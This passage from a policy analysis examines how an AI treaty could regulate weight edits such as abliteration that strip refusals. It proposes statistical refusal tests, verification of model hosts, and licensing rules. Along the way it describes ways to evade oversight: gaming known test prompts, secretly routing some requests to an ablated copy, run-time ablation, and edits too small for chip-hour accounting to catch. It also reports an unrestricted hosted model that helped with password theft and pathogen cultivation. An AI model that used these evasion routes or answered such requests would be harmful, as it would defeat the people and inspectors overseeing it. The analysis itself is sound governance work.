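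The study sets no threshold for either method and leaves that as a policy decision. To avoid testing every model, it suggests that researchers round several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits, measure how much their behaviour changes, and set a limit on rounding if the number of bits predicts the change. This looks unpromising for refusals, because Kaya found that the effect depends on the exact pattern of rounding errors.

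### A refusal test with a margin

A treaty could test refusals directly by giving the original and edited models the same set of dangerous requests, which the editor has not seen. The edit would be exempt only if the refusal rate did not fall by more than a stated margin. Increases in refusal would not count against it.

Any finite set of prompts leaves some uncertainty. If the original refuses a share $p_0$ of $n$ prompts and the edited model a share $p_1$, the standard error of the difference is approximately

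$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}+\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

With 400 prompts, a fall from 95% to 90% has a standard error of 1.85 percentage points. The fall is about 2.7 times that, which chance alone would rarely produce. A fall from 95% to 94% is only about 0.6 standard errors and could easily be noise. The test would need about 4,200 prompts for that one-point fall to reach two standard errors.

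This formula treats the two sets of answers as independent, which discards information when both models answer the same prompts. Suppose 22 prompts switch from refusal to compliance and 2 switch the other way. The refusal rate again falls from 95% to 90%, but in a prompt-by-prompt comparison, the net loss of 20 refusals is $20/\sqrt{24} \approx 4.1$ standard errors.

Drafters would also have to decide who bears the remaining uncertainty. If a regulator had to prove that the fall exceeded the margin, editors would benefit from small, inconclusive tests. The alternative is to make the editor show that the fall is probably below the margin $m$:

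$$(p_0-p_1)+1.645\,\mathrm{SE}\le m.$$

With the factor 1.645, an edit whose true fall equals the margin has about a 5% chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points and 400 prompts, a fall from 95% to 94% passes because the left-hand side is about 3.7 points. A fall from 95% to 92% fails because the left-hand side is about 5.9 points, but the same fall would pass with 2,000 prompts, which would reduce the left-hand side to about 4.3. An editor with a reasonably safe model would therefore have a reason to test it on more prompts.

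The 5-point margin is only an illustration. A limit in percentage points treats some unequal changes alike. A fall in the refusal rate from 95% to 90% doubles the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, while a fall from 60% to 55% raises that share only from 40% to 45%. A limit on the ratio of the share answered after the edit to the share answered before would capture this difference, but it would also penalise an edit that lowered a very cautious model's refusal rate from 99.5% to 99%.

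Averaging over all prompts can also hide a serious loss in one category. Suppose the test has four equal-sized categories and the model initially refuses 95% of requests in each. If an edit lowers the refusal rate for biological-weapons requests to 80% and raises it to 99% in the other three categories, the average falls by less than one percentage point. The margin should therefore apply to each category separately. Each category would then need several hundred prompts, because with only 100, an edit that caused no measured fall would narrowly fail the test.

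### The test applied to five edits

The table applies a 5-point margin to five kinds of edit, and any answer that does not comply counts as a refusal. The figures for rounding, ablation and hardening come from experiments by Agnihotri, Young, and Bhardwaj and their colleagues. The figures for the edit that reduces excessive refusal are invented and assume 400 prompts.

| Edit | Refusal of dangerous requests, before → after | Fall plus 1.645 standard errors | Exempt? |
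|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding of Qwen3-4B | 85% → 81% | 9.0 points | No |
| Merge of two Llama 2 chat models | About 100% after the merge | Close to zero | Yes |
| Refusal-direction ablation of Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% → 1.4% | 90.2 points | No |
| Edit that reduces excessive refusal | 95% → 94% | 3.7 points | Yes |
| Safety vector added to harden refusal in Llama 2 7B | 90.8% → 98.5% | None, because refusals rose | Yes |

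Ablation is the easy case for a test based on effect, because it usually reduces refusals so much that a few dozen prompts would reveal the change, even though automated judges often disagree about edited models' answers. The test would not catch every ablation, since a model trained to give longer refusals might still refuse almost everything after the edit. The edit could then be exempt, which would be the right result because the safeguard had survived.

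Rounding is a harder case. The rounded copy of Qwen3-4B had a measured fall of only 4 points, but it fails because a test with 300 prompts cannot rule out a fall of more than 5. Another common rounding method made the same model comply less often with unsafe requests, so that copy would pass. Someone who just wanted a smaller file could therefore lose the exemption by accident. To allow for this, a treaty could require publishers to repair or withdraw any copy that fails, but penalize them only if they published it knowingly.

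The merge passes because both parents refuse reliably. If only one of them did, drafters would have to choose which parent to compare the merge with. For example, a merge that refuses 80% of dangerous requests is 15 percentage points below a parent that refuses 95% and 20 points above one that refuses 60%. The more cautious parent is the better choice, because otherwise an editor could merge a safe model with an unsafe one and describe the result as an improvement on the unsafe one.

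An edit that reduces excessive refusal passes the test only if it leaves other refusals intact. Ordinary ablation would therefore fail, even if the editor only wanted the model to stop refusing harmless requests. The test set would also have to leave out borderline questions that the model should answer, such as which cleaning products are unsafe to mix. Otherwise, a successful edit would fail because the model answered them.

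The treaty always allows hardening, even if the edited model refuses so much that it becomes useless. The treaty doesn't need to address that problem, since it affects only the model's users.

### Small steps, repeated attempts and missing refusals

If the test compared each version with the one before it, small losses could add up. Suppose four edits in a row each lower the refusal rate by 3 points. With 2,000 prompts per test, all four would pass, but the rate would have fallen from 95% to 83%.

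Regulators of medical software face a similar problem when a company updates an approved algorithm many times, because its performance can gradually deteriorate. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep regularly occurred under approval policies that did not control the error rate. Two policies that did control it limited the deterioration and still approved most useful updates.

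For refusals, the simplest remedy is to compare every version with the original release, or with the last version that an auditor approved. After two edits, the 3-point losses would then add up to more than the margin. But this comparison requires knowing where a model came from, which the uploader may not know or disclose.

Repeated testing creates another loophole. An edit whose true fall equals the margin passes 5% of the time, so an editor who submitted ten equally bad versions would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. The test could allow fewer attempts or require stronger evidence for each. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the usual ways of controlling such errors assume the test data keep coming from the same source. Dangerous requests will change as people find new ways to misuse models,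 so testers would have to replace old prompts and measure the original model again each time.

An editor who knew the test prompts could also preserve refusals on those prompts and remove the rest. A test with secret prompts might still miss a backdoor that switches off refusals. A refusal test therefore works best against people who are careless or open about what they are doing, as many who publish edited models today are.

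Some models also refuse too rarely for the test to work. If a base model refuses 3% of dangerous requests, its refusal rate cannot fall by 5 points, so every edit to it would pass. Edits to a copy that someone had already ablated would also pass, unless the test compared the result with the original release. A model released without refusals needs a different rule, such as an audit of its dangerous abilities. Otherwise, a developer could exempt its users from the test by leaving out refusal training.

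### Who keeps the dangerous prompts

The test works only if the prompts stay secret, so somebody has to hold them. Government AI safety institutes are the obvious candidates, but a detailed set of questions about biological weapons could reveal what a government knows or worries about. Rival states might not trust each other's prompts, or might not want to give a foreign institute their companies' unpublished weights.

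Each institute could write its own prompts for an agreed list of harms and draw a random sample for each test. The institutes could also publish a separate practice set so that editors can check their models before submitting them. The institutes would have to secure the test results, since a model that fails may produce usable instructions. Testers could reduce this risk by cutting answers off early, but they would then miss refusals that come later.

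### Purpose in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons partly by purpose, because many toxic chemicals have legitimate uses. Under the definitions published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, a toxic chemical or an ingredient used to make one is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, agriculture, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

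The definition applies to toxic chemicals however they are made, so a new production method creates no loophole. The treaty also lists chemicals in Schedules, but the OPCW explains that these identify chemicals for verification and do not define chemical weapons. A new nerve agent can therefore be illegal before anyone adds it to a Schedule.

A treaty on AI could use the same structure. It would forbid removing safeguards except for permitted purposes and on a scale consistent with those purposes. A laboratory could plausibly say that it was testing safeguards if it kept one ablated model on an isolated machine, but not if it posted the model for anyone to download. The limit on scale matters because outsiders can see how widely someone shares a model more easily than they can establish intent. A purpose test would also spare people who damage a safeguard by accident.

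The analogy fails in several ways:

- **Quantity.** A gram of nerve agent is much less dangerous than a tonne, and inspectors can weigh a stockpile and watch its destruction. One copy of a model is enough to make a million more.
- **Later use.** A researcher's good purpose does not bind the people who later download the edited model.
- **Number of legitimate users.** Few people have a good reason to own a nerve agent, but many have an innocent reason to want a model that refuses less. A hobbyist who publishes an ablated model to get rid of pointless refusals may produce exactly the same file as someone planning an attack.

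A test based on purpose alone would therefore exempt much of the behaviour that a treaty might want to cover. Purpose is more useful for deciding exceptions. Exceptions of this kind appear in the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, for the most tightly controlled chemicals. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. An approved facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for those purposes, but must declare its activities and accept inspections. No country may hold more than one tonne in total, and a country that receives these chemicals from another may not pass them on to a third.

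Rules for edited models could have similar levels, but the levels would have to depend on the model's capability and the number of people with access instead of physical weight. Private research on a weak model might need no paperwork, while sharing an edited copy of a very capable model would need approval. A similar ban on passing models on would matter even more, since copying them costs almost nothing.

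### Excluded traits in European plant law

EU Regulation 2026/1388, on plants bred with new genomic techniques, exempts certain changes unless they have specified effects. These techniques make targeted changes to a plant's DNA or insert genes from plants it could interbreed with. The regulation was adopted on 17 June 2026 and entered into force on 16 July, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026). Most of it will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, the European Commission says, these plants remain subject to the existing rules on genetically modified organisms.

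The regulation creates two categories. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), category 1 plants are exempt from most of those rules. To qualify, a plant's genetic changes must be equivalent to what conventional breeding could produce, and they must not make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. All other plants made with these techniques fall into category 2 and need a risk assessment and authorisation, so a herbicide-tolerant plant belongs there even if its genetic change is tiny. EUbusiness' *EU final go ahead to new GMO techniques for plants* describes the reform as a move towards regulating plants by their final genetics instead of how breeders made them.

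An agreement on AI could similarly exempt routine weight changes unless they weaken a safeguard. The plant rules also allow for mistakes, since emergency measures can still apply to a category 1 plant that is likely to pose a serious risk.

But breeders must ask a public authority to verify category 1 status before they release a plant, and requiring the same of everyone who compresses a model at home would be unworkable. Someone who rounds a model's weights also may not know that its refusals have weakened, whereas a breeder who develops a herbicide-tolerant plant usually knows it, because tolerance is the goal. Refusal is also a matter of degree and depends on the prompts. The plant rules use conventional breeding as a standard of comparison, and model edits have no equivalent. It is too early to know how well the exclusion works even for plants, since it does not yet apply.

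### A combined clause

Drafters could combine an exemption by method with an effect test and licences based on purpose. Such a clause might read:

1. The rules on training do not apply to quantization, pruning, merging or any other weight change that involves no training run.
2. Paragraph 1 does not exempt a safety-relevant edit. A weight change is safety-relevant if it lowers a model's refusal rate more than 5 percentage points below that of the reference model in any listed category of dangerous request, whatever method produced it.
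3. The reference model is the last version that an auditor approved or, if there is none, the developer's original release. For a merge, it is the parent that refuses most often in that category.
4. Each party shall prohibit publishing a model with a safety-relevant edit, or offering access to it, without a licence.
5. A party may issue licences for research, safety testing and other listed purposes if the number of copies and users is consistent with the purpose. A licence holder may pass a copy only to another licence holder.
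6. Paragraphs 2 to 5 also apply to training runs that are too small for the rules on training.

Paragraph 4 is essential because an edit this small would fall below thresholds like those in the draft by Scher and colleagues, so it would need no approval even without the exemption. Paragraph 6 covers fine-tuning on harmful examples, which takes equally little compute. The clause doesn't restrict private edits, so a researcher would need a licence only to share an edited model or let others use it.

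The presumption in paragraph 1 keeps the number of tests down. If a model refuses 95% of the time, about one in 18 edits that have no effect on it would still fail by chance, even with 400 prompts in a single category. If regulators tested two million copies with such edits, they would wrongly flag more than 100,000. They could instead test only copies they had reason to suspect, such as those advertised as uncensored, but they would then miss many that nobody complained about.

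Governments would have to spend much more on writing and protecting the prompts, checking disputed answers and handling appeals than on computing power. Generating 300-token answers to 400 prompts with a 70-billion-weight model takes about $1.7\times10^{16}$ FLOP, slightly less than fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples. Some hobbyists and small companies would probably stop publishing harmless edits because they could not be sure of passing. Governments would also have to agree on the listed harms, the margin and every exception.

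The clause still does not cover run-time ablation. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise classify activation steering as a technique that does not modify the underlying model. Adding run-time changes to paragraph 2 would cover run-time ablation, but it would also bring ordinary product settings under the treaty.

More simply, a treaty could require people to label models whose safeguards they had knowingly weakened, or restrict only copies advertised as having no safeguards. Either rule would avoid most of the testing, but an uploader could evade it by changing the description. If a treaty only limits capability, even these simpler rules might not be worth the effort. The combined clause makes more sense where auditors approve models partly because they refuse harmful requests.

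## What inspectors could check and who could be bound

A treaty binds states, and each state has to bind people and companies through its own laws. Scher and colleagues note that the United States did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention with an implementing act in 1998. To protect safeguards, a state could regulate four acts: making an edit, publishing the edited weights, hosting the edited model for others, and releasing a model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

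| Act | Evidence it leaves | Who could observe it | What a state could promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the edit | An altered file on a private disk and a little ordinary-looking chip activity | The editor, colleagues and perhaps a cloud provider | That its own agencies and licensed laboratories will keep records |
| Publishing the weights | A public file, usually with a description and an uploader's account | Anyone, including other governments | That repositories on its territory will label, restrict or remove such copies |
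| Hosting the model | A web address, prices, payments and the model's answers | Any customer, and inspectors at the data centre | That hosts on its territory will hold licences and accept tests |
| Releasing a model with weak safeguards | A named developer, a release date and weights that anyone can test | Auditors before release, everyone afterwards | That developers will test their models before release and report the results |

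### Why chip monitoring would miss the edit

Published verification proposals do not claim to detect small edits. Scher and Thiergart examine how governments could verify where AI chips are, whether known chips are carrying out a large training run, and whether the model that testers evaluated is the one the developer uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s only in declared facilities. Inspectors there could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match.

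Someone editing weights could stay outside this system without hiding anything. Two H100s, which nobody would have to declare, have enough memory for a model with 70 billion weights and can finish the basic calculation in seconds. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis of hidden hardware.

An edit inside a declared facility would be almost as hard to notice. One check that Scher and Thiergart describe is a kind of bookkeeping: the operator records what its chips did, inspectors verify the records, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run. Suppose a facility with 10,000 H100s accounts for 99.9% of a day's work. The other 240 chip-hours could have produced at most about

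$$240 \times 3600 \times 10^{15} \approx 9\times10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That much compute is less than a tenth of the draft treaty's approval threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP, so it would satisfy the inspectors. But it is enough to ablate a model with 70 billion weights more than 100,000 times.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must exchange large amounts of gradient data, while chips running a model for users mainly send out text. Slow links between groups of, say, 128 chips would therefore hinder a large training run but still let each group serve users. Ablation requires no exchange of gradients and could easily be done within one group.

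Whistleblowers and interviews are more promising, because they can reveal almost any kind of violation. But they work only where several people know about the edit, as in a company or a government laboratory. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of AI systems that refuse to help anyone violate an international agreement, though ablation might remove that refusal too.

A state could therefore promise that its own agencies would record their edits, but other states would mostly have to trust that they did. The state could promise very little about edits that private citizens make at home.

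### Published copies and the repositories that hold them

People who publish an edited model usually want others to find it, so they describe it as abliterated or uncensored. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. They outnumbered the site's models with guardrails removed by other methods. The platform evidently does not ban abliterated models as a class. A state could require repositories on its territory to label such models, offer them only to licence holders or take them down.

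A repository that holds both the original and the edited file could also look for the edit by comparing the two, without prompting the model. Ablation changes every column of a matrix by a multiple of the refusal direction, so if the changes to many matrices shared the same direction, ablation would be a likely explanation. Ordinary rounding errors would not produce this pattern.

This comparison would be a reason to run a refusal test but could not replace one, because it shows how someone changed the weights, not how the change affected the model's behavior. Other edits also leave different patterns. Rounding an ablated copy's weights would blur the pattern, and an uploader might not disclose which model the copy came from.

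Once a repository has removed a file, it can block exact copies with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight produces a different hash. Removal also doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or copies on repositories in other countries. A duty on repositories would make edited models harder to find, which matters mostly for casual users.

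### Companies that host models without refusals

Some companies openly sell access to edited models. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto company, named after the technique, that launched an edited version of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 23 October.

The company says its models do security work that other models refuse. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a co-founder wants defenders to model attackers' behaviour so that they can "move as fast as possible". But Wright also cites a test by TechCrunch in which the company's AI granted requests for code to steal saved passwords and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. A security tester might use the password code, but helping someone cultivate a pathogen has nothing to do with the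 service's stated purpose.

Hosts are easier to regulate than private users because they have to attract customers. An inspector can open an account and send test requests. A foreign government can usually do the same without entering the country. States that do not trust each other could therefore check each other's promises about hosts to some extent.

The largest models also need equipment that a treaty might already cover. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) discusses models with 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed and corresponds to 1,280 gigabytes, so anyone who kept such a model in the memory of one group of chips would have to do it in a declared facility. This would not stop someone from editing the model elsewhere, since ablation can change one matrix at a time.

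Williams and colleagues list duties that a government could place on people who modify models: registering, keeping technical documentation, testing the result, adding new safeguards where they have altered the original ones, and reporting risks and incidents. The duty to add safeguards suits hosts particularly well, because a host can screen requests and answers even if the model no longer refuses anything. A licence could therefore let a company offer such a model to security testers as long as it blocked requests about biological weapons and checked who its customers were.

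Cloud providers may rent out chips without knowing which model a customer runs. Hadley wants companies that run models for others to make proportionate checks on customers who use stripped models at scale. Of the eight verification proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would require compute providers to verify their customers' identities.

Duties on hosts have three serious limits:

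- **Missing records.** On its page *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, the Palo Alto company promises to keep neither its customers' requests nor the model's answers. This protects privacy, but it would also leave investigators with little to examine after an attack. A treaty that required records would have to limit who could read them and for how long.
- **Substitutes.** AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers edited models from several providers through a single address and switches between them automatically. If one provider stopped, a customer might not even notice. A rule would have to cover the resellers and most of the hosts behind them.
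- **Location.** Hadley warns that someone could host a stripped frontier model in a permissive country and offer it to anyone with an account. Treaty members could put pressure on payment companies or block the site, but neither would stop a determined user.

### Checking which model a host runs

A treaty might require hosts to declare their models, and inspectors would then need to confirm that hosts were using the models they declared. The simplest check is to compare the hash of the host's file with the hash of the version an auditor approved. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch doesn't show whether the safeguards were removed, because rounding a model to 4 bits changes the hash as completely as ablation does. So auditors would have to approve and register every rounded version that a host wanted to use.

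A matching hash can also give false reassurance. The host could store the approved file and run a different one. It could also ablate the activations while the model runs, which leaves the stored weights untouched.

Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger check using trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that run only code both sides have agreed to. Inspectors could then confirm that the code and weights in use match those the testers evaluated. Run-time ablation needs extra instructions, so a check that covered all the code could detect it. But Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure against a well-resourced state.

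Inspectors could instead rerun a sample of past requests on the declared model and compare the answers with the originals. This could reveal both kinds of ablation if the sample included dangerous requests. The host would have to keep records, and inspectors would have to allow for small numerical differences between chips, which can change an answer even when the model is the same.

Tests of behaviour avoid most of these problems because they work however the host removed the refusals. They are also cheap when the host uses an ablated model for everyone. A host that cheats only some of the time is harder to catch. Suppose it declares the original Qwen3.8-27B, which refused 89.9% of harmful prompts in Young's tests, but sends a random 5% of requests to the edited copy, which refused 1.4%. The overall refusal rate would be

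$$0.95\times 89.9\% + 0.05\times 1.4\% \approx 85.5\%.$$

Inspectors would need to send each model about 440 prompts for this fall of 4.4 percentage points to reach two standard errors. If the host gave the edited copy only to selected customers, inspectors using ordinary test accounts would never reach it.

Checking every copy of a model is harder still. Scher and Thiergart say this would require inspectors to know about and monitor all the computing used to run it. One of their more promising ideas is to stop the weights from leaving a closely watched data centre, but this does not help once a developer has published them.

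### Rules at the moment of release

A release rule would apply to a developer before anyone else could edit the model. Governments already test some models at this stage, but the tests do not necessarily affect the release. Hadley gives the example of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On 23 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of the hosted version. The model reached step 17 of a 32-step cyberattack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and its guardrails did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

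Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3, publicly citing safety as a reason to delay publishing the weights. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had done so. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But people who download the weights can run them without the screening or monitoring, so only the training is sure to come with the model.

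The training offered little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison with Anthropic's models deserves some caution. However, CAISI had separately rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the Palo Alto company's edited version was on sale within weeks of Z.ai's announcement. The delay may still have given defenders time to prepare.

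The main American policy, an executive order of 2 June 2026, told agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release and a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under the test, as Hadley describes it, models count as "covered frontier models" based on what they can do. The order does not directly address the removal of safeguards by editing weights, so a developer could complete the review without finding out whether its safeguards survive an edit.

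Hadley proposes that developers of frontier open-weight models try to remove their own guardrails before release and publish the results. If the guardrails are easy to remove and the model is very capable, the developer might limit or cancel the release. Hadley knows of no developer that has published such a test for a major open-weight release. OpenAI came close with gpt-oss, but mainly measured what the modified copies could do rather than how hard they were to make.

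A standard set of attacks would make such results comparable. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes one called TamperBench, an open-source tool that simulates many ways of removing safeguards. With any public test, however, developers can prepare for the attacks it contains and neglect others.

The more basic problem is that the Waterloo researchers do not think today's defences can guarantee that a released model stays safe. A treaty that required safeguards to survive editing would in effect ban the release of capable open-weight models. Some governments might want such a ban, but they should propose it openly instead of setting a technical standard that nobody can meet. A more workable rule would require developers to test a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and would base the release decision on what that copy can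 do. A state can promise to enforce this rule, and other states can repeat the test once the weights are public, though by then it would be too late to withdraw them.

### Whether a rule for large hosts is worth having

Arms-control treaties have sometimes left out activities that nobody could check. In 1963, the Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Scher and colleagues say underground tests were left out because they were hard to detect. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground for decades, and in 1974 they agreed to limit those tests to 150 kilotons. The 1963 treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though it did not end the arms race.

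The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, by contrast, bans the weapons completely but has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme for years after joining. The convention still helped make these weapons so disreputable that no government openly defends having them, but it gave other states no reliable protection against Soviet weapons.

Like the test ban, a rule for large hosts would cover only visible activity. It wouldn't cover private edits, so some users would switch to private copies, much as nuclear testing moved underground. Running the largest models privately requires expensive hardware, but models that run on consumer graphics cards tend to catch up within about a year. The rule might therefore delay easy access to models that don't refuse requests by some months at each new level of ability. It would do much less about models that people can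 already run at home.

The main danger is that governments would see hosts complying and conclude that no edited models exist. An auditor might approve a riskier open-weight release because the treaty seemed to keep safeguards in place. To avoid this, auditors would have to assume that someone will remove the refusals from any published model. The treaty's burden would also fall on companies that operate openly, and some of them would move to countries outside it. If enough moved, the treaty would achieve little beyond inconvenience.

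Without any rule, anyone who can open an account and pay can use a capable model without refusals, even if they lack suitable hardware and don't know how to edit weights. A rule for hosts would block much of this access if the main hosting countries joined. For a treaty that permits models partly because of their safeguards, even a modest delay probably justifies licensing and testing a limited number of large hosts. The case is weaker for a treaty that only limits capability, because inspectors would do better to look for large training runs.
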